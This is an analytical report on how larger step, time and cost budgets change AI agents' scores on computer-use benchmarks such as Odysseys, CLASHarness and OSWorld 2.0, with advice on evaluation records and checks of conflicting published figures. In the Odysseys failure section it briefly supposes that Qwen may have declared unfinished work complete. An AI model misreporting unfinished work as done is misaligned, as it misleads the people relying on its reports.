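Raising the step cap has no effect on runs that hit a time limit first, as some EngiWorld runs did at five hours. Evaluators should use the same time limit for both caps and make it long enough for the slowest runs at the larger cap.

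Longer runs can also make prompts longer. When Yu and colleagues kept every screenshot, requests contained up to 112 images. Their usual setting keeps only the last three, however long the run lasts.

Software can also change between the two sets of runs. One of Yu and colleagues' comparisons used results from an earlier version of openJiuwen that didn't yet show the budget notice. Cole and colleagues alternated between full-limit and half-limit runs in their main test, so that any change in the service would affect both. They also gave agents a web snapshot from a fixed date, because live websites can change between runs.

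The experimenter also needs to check what the cap counts. OpenJiuwen's cap excludes shell commands, file reading and requests to look at the screen. Across 26 tasks in the image editor GIMP, its agent took 201 counted actions but made 331 model calls. Doubling this cap would not necessarily double the number of steps.

A longer run in a new harness can't be cleanly compared with an old leaderboard score, because changing the harness can itself change the score. Using the same step limits, Zhao and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 39.5 in their own harness and 34.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Reasoning effort can matter even more on individual tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 68.5 on their moving-scene task at medium effort and 46.7 at high effort, although that task has only ten scenes.

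### Which tasks, and how many more steps?

An extension is most useful on tasks where many runs reached the old cap without succeeding. Rerunning only those tasks from the start exaggerates the gain, because some would have passed on a second attempt under the old cap, and tasks that passed by luck the first time aren't retested. To avoid this, the evaluator can rerun every task, or rerun the selected tasks under both caps.

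Resuming the capped runs avoids this problem, but the evaluator has to restore the machine, the agent's history and the harness's counters. Giving the unfinished work to a new agent is a different experiment. Cole and colleagues gave each of 192 finished submissions on two tasks to a new run of the same model, which had one more hour but not the earlier run's history. Scores rose by only half a point on average. As the researchers point out, this measures how much a new run improves the work in an hour, and a longer original run might have gained more.

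The choice of tasks also limits how far the result applies. Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a leading agent's average score was at least two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the ceiling. The remaining tasks had plenty of room for improvement, so extra time may improve scores less on ordinary engineering work.

The extension should be large enough for the work that remains. An agent that has entered five of ten surgeons in a spreadsheet by step 100 probably needs about another 100 steps. Raising the cap to 120 would show no gain in binary completion, even if the agent were working steadily.

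Testing several budgets is safer than testing one. In OWE-Bench, each doubling of the time limit raised the Claude models' scores by about two points at the shortest limits but about ten at the longest. An evaluator who stopped after the first doubling would have badly underestimated the value of more time.

### Records to keep

Five kinds of records make the results much easier to interpret:

- The settings: the cap, what counts towards it, what the agent knew about it, and the versions of the model and harness.
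- The number of steps, actions and model calls in each run, and how long it took.
- How each run ended. In OWE-Bench's 2,912 main runs, 91% ended with the agent's own final submission and 7% reached the time limit without one. The other 2% broke off for technical reasons or had no recorded ending.
- The step of first success on each task, or the partial score at each budget.
- The number of runs that were still active at the old cap and had not yet succeeded.

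To find the step at which the agent first succeeds, the evaluator should grade copies of the machine. Some checkers operate the applications themselves, which could disturb the rest of the run if they did it on the agent's own machine. In one of Yu and colleagues' GIMP tasks, for example, the checker tried to export the image through the program, and no file appeared.

With partial scores, evaluators should avoid reporting only the best score so far. That score can never fall, but it credits the agent with choosing its best version even though the agent doesn't know which one that is. In OWE-Bench, an agent's best submitted version scored a little under two points higher than its final one on average, and on some tasks most of that difference was grading noise.

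If the success rate stays flat after the cap is raised, that is more informative when more runs were still active at the old cap. In the earlier example, success rose from 40% at 100 steps to 60% at 200. Suppose two of the six unsuccessful runs had ended themselves before step 100. Only the other four could then use the extra steps, and two of them succeeded. If all four had failed, that would have been some evidence of a capability limit. But if all six had ended before step 100, the success rate would have stayed at 40% whatever the agent could have done with more steps.

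## What happened when Odysseys doubled the budget from 100 to 200 steps?

When Jang and colleagues raised the step cap in Odysseys from 100 to 200, the share of tasks Claude Opus 4.6 completed rose from 44.5% to 76.5%. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, completed only one of 76 hard tasks under either cap. The researchers concluded that the old cap had held Opus back, while Qwen lacked the ability to do the tasks. Their data mostly support both conclusions, but some of the published figures contradict each other, and Qwen's result covers only hard tasks, which it almost never completed anyway.

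### The tasks and the judge

To build the Odysseys tasks, Jang and colleagues recruited 248 people in the US and UK to label 2,380 episodes from their own Chrome histories, then kept 696 of the episodes. GPT-5.4 joined related episodes into 90 longer tasks. The researchers wrote another 30 tasks themselves and picked 80 hard ones from several hundred that GPT-5.4 had generated. Of the resulting 200 tasks, 45 are easy, 46 medium and 109 hard, and agents attempt them all on the live web. One hard task is to plan a summer trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a game, a hotel and a local restaurant at each stop, and put the itinerary in an online document.

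The 200 tasks have 1,225 requirements in total, and a Gemini model judges each one separately. A requirement counts if the agent meets it at any step, so taking extra steps can't undo a success.

To test the judge, people marked 120 of Opus's runs. They agreed with the judge on 92.6% of them about whether the agent had fully completed the task. People confirmed 90.1% of the runs that the judge had passed, and the judge passed 97.0% of the runs that people had passed, so the judge passed about 8% more runs than people did. Lowering both of Opus's scores to correct for this would still leave a gain of about 30 points. However, the 120 runs seem to come from the 100-step experiment, and the judge could be less accurate on runs with twice as many screenshots.

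### What the extra steps achieved

| | Opus 4.6, all 200 tasks | Opus 4.6, 76 hard tasks | Qwen-3.5-9B, same 76 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed within 100 steps | 89 (44.5%) | 7 or 8 (about 10%) | 1 (1.3%) |
| Completed within 200 steps | 153 (76.5%) | 49 (64.5%) | 1 (1.3%) |
| Runs that hit the 200-step cap | 29 (14.5%) | Not reported | 8 (10.5%) |
| Published upper bound | 86.0% | Not reported | 11.8% |

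Opus's success rate rose from 44.5% at 100 steps to 50.5% at 120, 59.5% at 150, 67.0% at 180 and 76.5% at 200. It completed 12 more tasks in the first 20 extra steps, 18 more in the next 30, 15 more in the 30 after that, and 19 more in the last 20. Opus was gaining fastest just before the new cap, so a cap of 250 would probably have raised its score further.

Opus failed 111 tasks with a budget of 100 steps, and it completed 64 more tasks in total with 200. If its first 100 steps went the same way in both experiments, the 100-step limit caused at least 58% of those failures.

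Jang and colleagues also divided each run's partial score by its number of steps. The average was 1.06% per step with the 100-step cap and 1.08% with the 200-step cap. They infer that Opus was still doing useful work after step 100. This seems right, because runs that ended before step 100 should contribute about the same to both averages, so the longer runs must have kept earning credit at roughly their earlier rate. For example, a run that had met three of six requirements by step 100 would need to meet the other three by step 200 to keep the same ratio.

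Qwen succeeded in one of its 76 runs and hit the 200-step cap in eight others. If all eight had gone on to succeed, its success rate would have been 9/76, or 11.8%, which matches the published bound. Opus completed 49 of the same tasks, so continuing Qwen's runs past 200 steps could not have brought it close to Opus.

The flat curve is weaker evidence than the bound. Odysseys doesn't report how many of Qwen's runs were still going at step 100. The eight capped runs failed despite having 100 extra steps, but the other 67 failed runs ended before step 200, and many of them may have ended before step 100. Any run that ended before step 100 provides no evidence about what Qwen does with extra steps. With only one attempt at each of the 76 tasks, the experiment also can't rule out a small gain.

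Qwen also lacks 200-step results for four of the 80 hard tasks in the generated set. If those runs crashed, a cautious evaluator would count them as possible successes, for an upper bound of (1 + 8 + 4)/80, or 16%.

More importantly, Qwen's 200-step test left out all the easy and medium tasks. At 100 steps, Qwen completed 14 of the 45 easy tasks and 8 of the 46 medium ones, leaving 69 failures on tasks much closer to its level. It averaged 78.3 steps across the whole benchmark, so a fair number of those failed runs probably ended at the 100-step limit, and some might have succeeded with 200.

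### The curve that flattened too early

Opus gained 32 points when Odysseys doubled the budget from 100 to 200 steps, although its results under the 100-step cap had suggested that it was running out of tasks it could do. All the models followed a similar pattern under that cap, with success staying near zero for about 15 steps, climbing between steps 20 and 70, and rising more slowly after about step 80. In an earlier draft, Jang and colleagues took this pattern as a sign that each model was approaching a "practical ceiling", a phrase the project's home page also uses.

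The mix of tasks probably explains the slowdown. Within 100 steps, Opus completed 44 of the 45 easy tasks, 33 of the 46 medium tasks and 12 of the 109 hard ones. It must have finished most of the short tasks by step 80, while most of the long ones needed more than 100 steps. Only 14 easy and medium tasks remained, so at least 50 of the 64 extra completions had to come from hard tasks. When a benchmark mixes short and long tasks, the curve can level off after the agent finishes the short ones and before it finishes the long ones, even if it can do both.

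Run lengths were a better guide. Opus's partly successful runs averaged 97.4 steps, so nearly all of them must have ended at or near the 100-step cap. This suggested a budget limit before anyone raised the cap.

Jang and colleagues also used the 100-step curves to judge weaker models. They attributed the shallow slopes of GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen-3.5-9B and the larger Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B to "fundamental capability gaps", but they tested only Qwen-3.5-9B with more steps. GPT-5.4 Mini completed 10.5% of the tasks and averaged 41.7 steps per run. With that average, at most 41.7% of its runs can have used all 100 steps, so more steps could raise its completion rate to about 52% at most. A large gain is therefore possible, although the low average also means that the model often stopped early.

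Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have been a more interesting model to extend. It completed 31.0% of the tasks and averaged 80.4 steps, close to Opus's 81.3. If its runs ended the same way as Opus's, it might also have gained a lot.

### Figures that don't agree

Four of the published figures for Opus conflict with other figures or need explanation. Jang and colleagues don't discuss these discrepancies, but readers can check them using the counts and percentages in the paper and its earlier draft.

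Odysseys gives Opus's starting score at 100 steps as both 44.5% and 86/200, but 86/200 is 43.0%. A score of 44.5% is 89 tasks, which matches the total of 44 easy, 33 medium and 12 hard tasks. The 86 could be a slip, or it could be the number of tasks Opus had completed by step 100 in the new experiment, although the paper gives 44.5% for that point on the curve as well. The gain is 64 tasks if the starting count was 89 and 67 if it was 86.

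The published upper bound of 86.0% at 200 steps fits the other counts only if ten of the 29 capped runs had already met every requirement. That could easily happen if, for example, an agent kept checking finished work until it ran out of steps. Qwen's one success and eight capped runs add up exactly to its published bound without that assumption.

The share of Opus's failures that ended at the 200-step cap depends on how many capped runs passed. If ten passed, 19 of the 47 remaining failures (40%) ended at the cap and 28 ended earlier. If none passed, most of the failures would have ended at the cap, with 29 there and 18 earlier.

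The paper reports that Opus hit the 100-step cap on 39% of tasks, which would be 78 of 200. Even if all 78 of those runs had failed, the upper bound at 100 steps would be (89 + 78)/200, or 83.5%. Continuing the same runs can never raise the upper bound, yet the bound at 200 steps is 86.0%. In terms of runs, at least 33 would have ended on their own in failure by step 100, but only 28 by step 200.

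The 39% probably comes from an older and easier set of tasks. The draft by Jang and colleagues, written when Odysseys had only 120 tasks, contains the same sentence with the same percentage. They later added 80 tasks, all of them hard, so the share of capped runs should have risen. A capped-failure share of 41.5% would be enough to remove the contradiction.

Another explanation is that Opus restarted every task from the beginning for the 200-step experiment. Some runs would then have gone differently by chance, particularly on live websites, so the old and new bounds wouldn't have to agree. But it would be quite a coincidence for the new runs to have exactly the same 44.5% success rate at step 100 as the old ones.

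The draft reported a 52.9% success rate for Opus on the original 120 tasks at 100 steps. The final paper's figures imply at least 64% on the same set, because Opus completed 77 of the easy and medium tasks alone. The extra successes can't have come from a larger budget. Jang and colleagues may have graded the runs again with a better judge, since the judge's agreement with people on full completion rose from 86.0% in the draft to 92.6% in the final paper. The final paper names one judge model for all its experiments, so this change shouldn't affect the comparison between 100 and 200 steps.

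The May 2026 web version repeats the 86/200 figure, the 29 capped runs and the 86.0% bound. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, also keeps the 44.5% headline score.

These discrepancies are far too small to cancel Opus's gain. They matter more for estimates of how much more Opus could have gained with over 200 steps, because those estimates depend on how many runs were still unfinished at the cap.

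### The failures that remained

Jang and colleagues found three common patterns in Opus's failures at 200 steps. In the most common one, Opus gathered plenty of information but never wrote the document or summary the user had requested. For example, in a task about a birthday weekend in New York, it spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates for every weekend in May and filtering baseball games. It never opened the individual event pages to record prices and venues, and it used all 200 steps without writing the trip plan.

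In other runs, Opus abandoned a method that was working. On a task about clinical trials, it had opened seven or eight relevant pages in the browser when it switched to fetching the data with a Python script. It never filled in the document and met none of the seven requirements. Extra steps would have helped only if Opus had noticed that switching was a mistake and gone back to the browser.

Opus also struggled with tasks that cover many similar items. In a survey of the academic job market, it took about 175 steps to compile details of Indiana University's graduate programme, then ran out of steps before comparing programmes. A larger cap might have been enough, but if each programme took around 175 steps, even 400 steps would have covered only about two.

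Odysseys takes these patterns as evidence that agents have trouble with the structure of long tasks. It suggests dividing the work among several agents or having the agent plan around its step budget. It also argues that at least 14% of the tasks failed for reasons other than too little computation. That figure comes from the 86.0% bound, which leaves 28 failed runs that the agent ended itself, although fresh attempts might have solved some of those tasks.

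Two of the three examples, the birthday and job-market runs, aren't among those 28 runs. Both used all their steps, so they count as possible successes in the upper bound. That assumption can be generous. In the birthday run, the agent spent 140 steps on research without writing anything, and it may well do the same with another hundred.

Qwen often switched aimlessly between tabs instead, which Jang and colleagues interpret as a capability limit. That is plausible for the runs they describe, but they don't report how many of the 67 self-ended or otherwise unfinished runs followed this pattern. An agent that only switched tabs would eventually reach the step cap, and nearly 90% of Qwen's runs stopped before reaching it. For most of the failures, it is therefore more useful to ask why the run ended. Qwen may have declared unfinished work complete or decided that it couldn't continue.

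A missing final answer is a less likely explanation. The Qwen models often ended a run without reporting what they had found, so the researchers added a prompt asking for a summary at the end. The paper doesn't describe a similar prompt for Opus.

### Later results

Other teams have since raised scores on Odysseys without raising the 100-step cap. In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues replaced the usual mouse and keyboard interface with a terminal in which the model writes code to control the browser. GPT-5.4 completed 60.1% of the tasks within 100 steps, compared with 33.5% in the original experiment. Salakhutdinov (2026), an Odysseys researcher, congratulated the team in May on taking first place on the leaderboard.

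Webwright kept the same cap but fits more work under it, because a single step can run a script that fills in an entire form or searches several pages. Lu and colleagues also made it harder for the model to stop early. Before it can declare a task done, it has to run a final script in a fresh folder, save screenshots and pass its own check of the result. GPT-5.4 averaged 76.1 steps in this harness, up from 64.4 in the original experiment. The higher score could come from doing more in each step, fewer premature endings, or both. Either way, many of GPT-5.4's original failures were not fixed limits of the model.

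Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2026), in *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, tested dividing the work among agents. A manager model splits the task into parts, gives them to as many as four agents working at once, and revises the plan as results come in. Each agent ran Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger relative of the model that had gained nothing from the increase to 200 steps. Each task had a three-hour limit.

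| Setup | Model doing the browsing | Limit per task | Tasks fully completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, Jang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 steps | 44.5% |
| One agent, Jang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 steps | 76.5% |
| One agent, Jang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 100 steps | 33.5% |
| Code in a terminal, Lu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 100 steps | 60.1% |
| One agent, Koh and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 3 hours | 8.5% |
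| Up to four agents with a Qwen3.6-27B manager, Koh and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 3 hours | 32.0% |
| Up to four agents with an Opus 4.6 manager, Koh and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 3 hours | 34.0% |

Most of the improvement didn't require a stronger manager, since Qwen3.6-27B managing copies of itself did almost as well as Opus 4.6 managing them. With Opus as manager, success rose from 22.2% to 82.2% on the easy tasks, from 11.1% to 46.7% on the medium ones, and from 1.8% to only 9.2% on the hard ones.

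Training can also raise scores without a larger step budget. *WebAnything (2026)* trained a web agent on 5,856 recorded runs and tested it on the easy tasks in Odysseys. On the 44 tasks with valid results both before and after training, the trained agent met 54 of 208 requirements, up from 41. The untrained agent had fully completed only 2 of the 45 easy tasks.

Koh and colleagues also plotted success against the number of actions, and the single agent's curve levelled off earlier than the group's. The three-hour limit may be part of the reason. The single agent's median time was 162 minutes, so half of its runs took at least 90% of the time allowed, and the limit may have cut many of them short. Four agents working at once can also do up to twelve hours of work in three hours, so the group had a larger budget as well as a different way of working.

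## What have longer runs changed on other computer-use benchmarks?

Longer runs on Odysseys produced one large gain and one flat result, and results on other benchmarks fall between the two. Agents that seldom reached the old step cap gained almost nothing from a higher one, while agents that often reached it usually gained something. Even so, most of the runs that had hit the old cap still failed under the higher one. On one benchmark, the success rate barely changed when the cap first doubled, then more than doubled when the cap doubled again.

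### Six models under three caps

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same 600 tasks with caps of 20, 30 and 40 steps. In these tasks, other AI agents have left conflicting information. For example, one agent may report that a software update went well while a dashboard shows that it is failing. The tested agent has to find out what is true, often repair the damage, and then finish properly, for instance by releasing a shared lock. It succeeds only if it passes every required check, about 5.5 per task. The reference solutions take 10.3 steps on average and 18 at most, so they all fit within the 20-step cap, though some only just.

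| Model | Success at 20 steps | At 30 | At 40 | Capped at 20 | Capped at 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 25.7% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.8% | 20.7% | 21.3% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5% | 23.5% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 40.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.8% | 19.0% | 29.2% | 66.8% | 19.2% |
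| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 89.2% | 44.0% |

The two Claude models rarely reached 20 steps, and each gained less than two points when the limit was raised to 40. Opus 5 reached the 20-step limit in only three runs, so finishing those would have added at most half a point. It completed 11 more tasks with the 40-step limit, so at least eight of the extra completions had another cause. Chance alone could explain them, since each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Agents are also given their step budget, so Opus 5 may have worked a little differently because it knew it had more steps.

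The Gemini models hit the cap far more often and gained between 6.5 and 16.3 points, but most of their capped runs had other problems. Gemini 3.7 Flash hit the cap in 244 runs at 20 steps and 15 at 40, yet it completed only 41 more tasks with the higher cap. If its 20-step runs had continued to 40 steps, about five in six of the runs that no longer hit the cap would still have failed.

An appendix suggests that Gemini 3.7 Flash graded its own 20-step runs, which would have raised its score on them by about 1.5 points compared with the usual judge, but the budget table lists the usual judge for those runs. If the appendix is right, the model gained slightly more from longer runs than the reported scores show.

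### The agent that needed 40 steps

Lai and colleagues sort the models into three types. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are concise planners, which finish or give up well before the step cap. Gemini 3.5 Flash is the second type, which gets stuck in repetitive loops. Models of the third type explore at length before they act, so their scores under a short cap are well below what they can do. The main example of this type is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Lai and colleagues also ran with a cap of 60 steps.

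| Cap | Success | Capped | Upper bound | Average calls per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 12.8% | 66.8% | 80% | 19.4 |
| 30 | 19.0% | 46.8% | 66% | 27.3 |
| 40 | 29.2% | 19.2% | 48% | 32.2 |
| 60 | 30.7% | 3.3% | 34% | 35.0 |

At 20 steps, the model's eventual success rate could have been anywhere from 13% to 80%. By 60 steps, the range had narrowed to between 31% and 34%. The measured success rate rose unevenly, by 6.2 points from 20 to 30 steps, 10.2 points from 30 to 40, and 1.5 points from 40 to 60. Lai and colleagues suggest that the agent needed a minimum number of steps to finish anything because it had to inspect logs and images before it could start a repair.

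The paper calls 30.7% a "genuine performance ceiling for the model architecture". Few runs hit the step cap, so more steps alone would add very little. But every run used the same harness and reasoning effort, so the experiment doesn't test what the model would achieve with different ones.

Which Gemini model scored higher also depended on the step cap. Gemini 3.7 Flash led Gemini 3.8 Flash by 7.5 points at 20 steps and by 7.0 at 30. At 40 steps, Gemini 3.8 Flash led by 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. Its lead was clearer when each model had about as many steps as it could use. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 30.7% with 60 steps, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 27.2% with 40.

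The benchmark's top score has a similar problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the main table at 28.7%, but it had 40 steps while most of the other models had 20. Its runs averaged 26.1 steps, so at least 30% of them went past step 20. With 40 steps each, its lead over Claude Opus 5 shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.7, and Gemini 3.8 Flash moves ahead of both. Lai and colleagues say that GPT-6 Astra, like Gemini 3.8 Flash, benefits from longer exploration. Its run lengths make this plausible, but their comparison of step caps doesn't include GPT-6 Astra.

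### Was Gemini 3.5 Flash only looping?

Gemini 3.5 Flash's results are the hardest to interpret because 44% of its runs were still unfinished at the new cap of 40 steps. Its success rate more than quadrupled under that cap, while the upper bound on its success rate fell from 92% to 57%.

Lai and colleagues attribute its capped runs to repeated commands and excessive reasoning. They contrast this with Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose extra steps they consider productive. The scores alone don't separate the two models so neatly. One way to compare them is to divide the number of extra successes by the fall in the number of capped runs between 20 and 40 steps:

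| Model | Fewer capped runs | More successes | Successes per 100 fewer capped runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 286 | 98 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 146 | 39 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 271 | 60 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 229 | 41 | 18 |

These are net changes between separate sets of runs, so they are only a rough guide. By this measure, Gemini 3.5 Flash made better use of the extra steps than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

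The cost figures don't settle whether the extra steps were productive either. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cost per completed task fell from $4.44 at 20 steps to $3.50 at 40, which Lai and colleagues take as a sign of productive work. They describe Gemini 3.5 Flash's cost of $8.69 per completed task at 40 steps as inflated, but their cost table gives $39.54 at 20 steps, so its cost apparently fell even more steeply. The comparison may be unsound, because these figures imply that the whole 40-step experiment cost less than the 20-step one. The two calculations probably used different prices.

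Lowering Gemini 3.5 Flash's reasoning effort from high to low helped about as much as doubling its step budget. With low effort, it completed 13.5% of the tasks in 20 steps and hit the cap in only 38.7% of runs. With high effort, it needed 40 steps to reach 13.0%. Many of its high-effort failures at 20 steps could therefore be prevented without a more capable model or a larger budget.

### A flat result from an agent that stops early

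*OSWorld 2.0* extends runs much further. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the benchmark's 108 tasks with a cap of 150 steps, and roughly the same share with caps of 300 and 500. The main table gives 13.0% (14 tasks) at 500 steps, a difference of about one task.

More than tripling the step cap, to 500, did not help GPT-5.5, apparently because it typically stopped well before the cap with much of the work undone. It earned 49.5% of the available partial credit and used 95.2 steps on average. At most 19% of its runs can have reached 500 steps, because a larger share would have pushed the average higher. For the same reason, at most 63% can have reached step 150, and the true figure could be far lower.

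This is good evidence that a higher cap alone won't improve GPT-5.5's results in this harness. As with Qwen on Odysseys, it is weaker evidence about what the model could do if it kept working.

Other agents on the same benchmark work for much longer. Average run lengths show how many of them must have gone past 150 steps. If a share p of runs did so, the average can't exceed

150(1 − p) + 500p

because the remaining runs used at most 150 steps each. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318.4 steps when it took one action at a time, so p must be at least 48%. The table applies the same calculation to the results from June 2026, all with a 500-step cap. It doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

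| Model | Actions per step | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Average steps | Runs past step 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 190.5 | At least 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 160.7 | At least 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318.4 | At least 48% |
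| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95.2 | Unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253.3 | At least 30% |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | 326.7 | At least 50% |
| Kimi 2.6 | One | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179.3 | At least 8% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | One | 2.8% | 21.5% | 173.5 | At least 7% |

A 150-step cap would have cut short at least about half of Opus 4.7's single-action runs, so GPT-5.5's flat curve is a poor guide to how changing the cap would affect Opus 4.7. Long runs don't guarantee success. MiniMax M3 used the most steps of any model in the table but completed only five tasks.

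*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that progress depends less on longer budgets than on agents that keep track of the task and correct their mistakes. The test of GPT-5.5 supports this for one agent that stops early. The same test on Opus 4.7 or MiniMax M3 would be more convincing, since they are much more likely to still be working when they reach the cap.

### Flat at 100 steps, rising at 200

Doubling Gemini 3 Flash's step cap from 50 to 100 on CUA-World-Long would have produced almost no improvement. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) introduced this benchmark, which has 200 tasks, each in a different piece of software. An AI agent studied how other agents had failed, then designed each task to be harder than the existing ones for that program. The researchers checked every task by hand. Many take a person more than 200 steps.

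| Cap | Tasks completed | Success | Change from the previous cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 4 | 2.0% | – |
| 100 | 5 | 2.5% | +1 task |
| 200 | 13 | 6.5% | +8 tasks |
| 500 | 15 | 7.5% | +2 tasks |
| 2,000 | 23 | 11.5% | +8 tasks |

Aggarwal and colleagues think most of the tasks can't be finished in 100 steps. If so, the early flat stretch is due to the length of the tasks and would probably appear for any agent that takes one small action at a time.

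The curve seemed to level off again when raising the cap from 200 to 500 added only two tasks, but raising it to 2,000 added eight more. The curve's exact shape is uncertain because there were so few successes, but stopping at either flat stretch would have missed tasks that were solved under a higher cap.

The last gain was expensive. With a 2,000-step cap, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 1,300 steps and $16 per task. At least 53% of its runs must have gone past step 500, which is more than 100 runs, yet it completed only eight more tasks than before. Its average partial score rose from 36.2 to 38.7 out of 100. Up to 65% of the runs could still have hit the new cap, so some further gain remains possible. (When a second model checked the work each time the agent tried to stop, success reached 14.0% under the same cap.)

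The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, adds some uncertainty to these small gains. It also judged its own runs. In a check on 60 of those runs on a related set of tasks, people agreed with its verdict on 56 (93.3%). A similar error rate on CUA-World-Long would affect about 13 of the 200 verdicts, more than the eight tasks gained at the end. Such errors would matter less if they were equally common at both caps, but longer runs may be harder to judge.

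### When money runs out before steps

GPT-5.4 made the largest gain of any agent in these experiments, from 3.0% (6 tasks) to 27.5% (55 tasks) on CUA-World-Long. Aggarwal and colleagues raised the step cap from 500 to 2,000 and also removed a cost cap of $5 per task. The cost cap, rather than the step cap, had been stopping the agent. GPT-5.4 spent its $5 within about 100 steps, so it seldom came near 500.

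Without the cost cap, GPT-5.4 averaged about $18 and 242 steps per task, less than half the original cap of 500 steps. At least 52% of its runs must therefore have ended before step 500, so removing the cost cap alone might have produced most of the gain. The old failures were still budget limits in a broad sense, since the agent could do many of the tasks with more resources. But a report that listed only step caps would have led readers to blame the step limit instead of the cost limit.

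The cost cap may have had a small effect on Gemini 3 Flash as well. At its average price per step over the longer runs, 500 steps would cost about $6, slightly more than the $5 limit. Early steps were probably cheaper, and many of its failed runs did reach step 500. Still, some of the gain between 500 and 2,000 steps may have come from the extra money.

The looser limits reversed the order of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the only two models that Aggarwal and colleagues reran. Under the original caps, Gemini 3 Flash led with 7.5%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 6.0%, Kimi K2.5 with 5.5% and GPT-5.4 with 3.0%. Under the looser ones, GPT-5.4 completed more than twice as many tasks as Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet 4.6 typically spent its $5 in about 150 steps, so it might also have scored much higher with looser limits.

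### Rising, then flat

On the DeskCraft benchmark, the success rate of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stopped rising long before the 300-step limit. Wang, Xiong and colleagues built the benchmark around desktop software, including the 3D program Blender and the video editor Kdenlive (*DeskCraft*, 2026). It has 386 standard tasks and 152 interactive ones, in which a simulated user may answer questions or change the request midway. The researchers gave Kimi K2.6 up to 300 steps and counted how many tasks it had successfully completed by each earlier point.

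The agent's success rate rose from 17.0% at 25 steps to 34.3% at 100, then rose slightly to 34.9% at 150 and 35.7% at 181. No task succeeded after step 200.

Kimi K2.6's retrospective score at step 100 of the longer runs is only half a point above its separate result of 33.8% on the standard tasks in the benchmark's main table. So the larger budget doesn't seem to have made the model work more slowly at the start.

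Wang and colleagues write that the extra steps added 13 successful tasks after step 100, including four after step 150. That count needs explaining, because the rise from 34.3% to 35.7% is only 1.4 points, which would be about five of the 386 standard tasks or about eight of all 538 tasks.

The percentages most likely cover only the standard tasks, while the count of 13 extra successes covers both sets. The 34.3% is close to the model's main score on the standard tasks, whereas its main scores on both sets combine to about 31.5%. On this reading, five of the extra successes came from standard tasks and eight from interactive ones. This also fits the four late successes, because the rise of 0.8 points after step 150 is about three standard tasks, which leaves one interactive task. The interactive tasks would then have gained about five points from the longer runs, noticeably more than the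 standard ones. Wang and colleagues don't give this breakdown, so it is a guess.

As with the other flat results, how much we can infer from this plateau depends on how many of Kimi K2.6's runs were still going at step 200.

Repeated attempts helped Kimi K2.6 much more than longer ones. On a subset of the standard tasks, it succeeded 28.7% of the time on a single attempt but completed 45.6% of the tasks at least once in six attempts. Many of its failures were on tasks that it could sometimes do. A plateau in a single set of long runs therefore shows that continuing those attempts didn't help, but it doesn't show that the model can't do the tasks.

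### A small gain from a very short cap

*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) has 275 tasks that ask an agent to do data-science work on an Ubuntu desktop, such as writing a script that calculates a new column from a dataset and then charts it. Raising the cap from only 15 steps to 50 increased the success rate from 24.54% to 25.81%, or by three or four tasks, and the average score from 0.55 to 0.57 out of 1.

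The starting figure matches the main result for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so Rahman and colleagues probably extended that model's runs. GPT-4o's successful runs took about 10 steps on average. They conclude that the step budget isn't the main limit on performance, which is reasonable for this model.

OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent would have been a better test. It almost always used up its budget, and its successful runs averaged 15.00 steps, exactly the cap, so practically every success must have used the full budget. The agent may have needed every step, or it may have finished some tasks earlier without declaring them done. Either way, it completed less than 10% of the tasks and had a very high upper bound, so a flat result for this agent would have been much more informative than one for GPT-4o.

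### Gains under the same cap

Switching to a newer model under the same step cap has often raised scores more than giving an older model a larger cap. On DSAgentBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 9.2% of tasks and Sonnet 4.6 completed 56.7%, both with 15 steps. On OSWorld 2.0, success in the single-action setting rose from 13.9% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 18.5% with Opus 4.8 under the same 500-step cap, while the average run became 40% shorter.

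A step cap that is high enough for one model can be too low for its successor, but the Gemini models in CLASHarness show that this doesn't happen with every release. Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 18.5% of the tasks in 20 steps, more than Gemini 3.5 Flash completed in 40, and it hit the 20-step cap much less often. But Gemini 3.8 Flash hit that cap more often than Gemini 3.7 Flash and scored lower, even though it did better when given enough steps.

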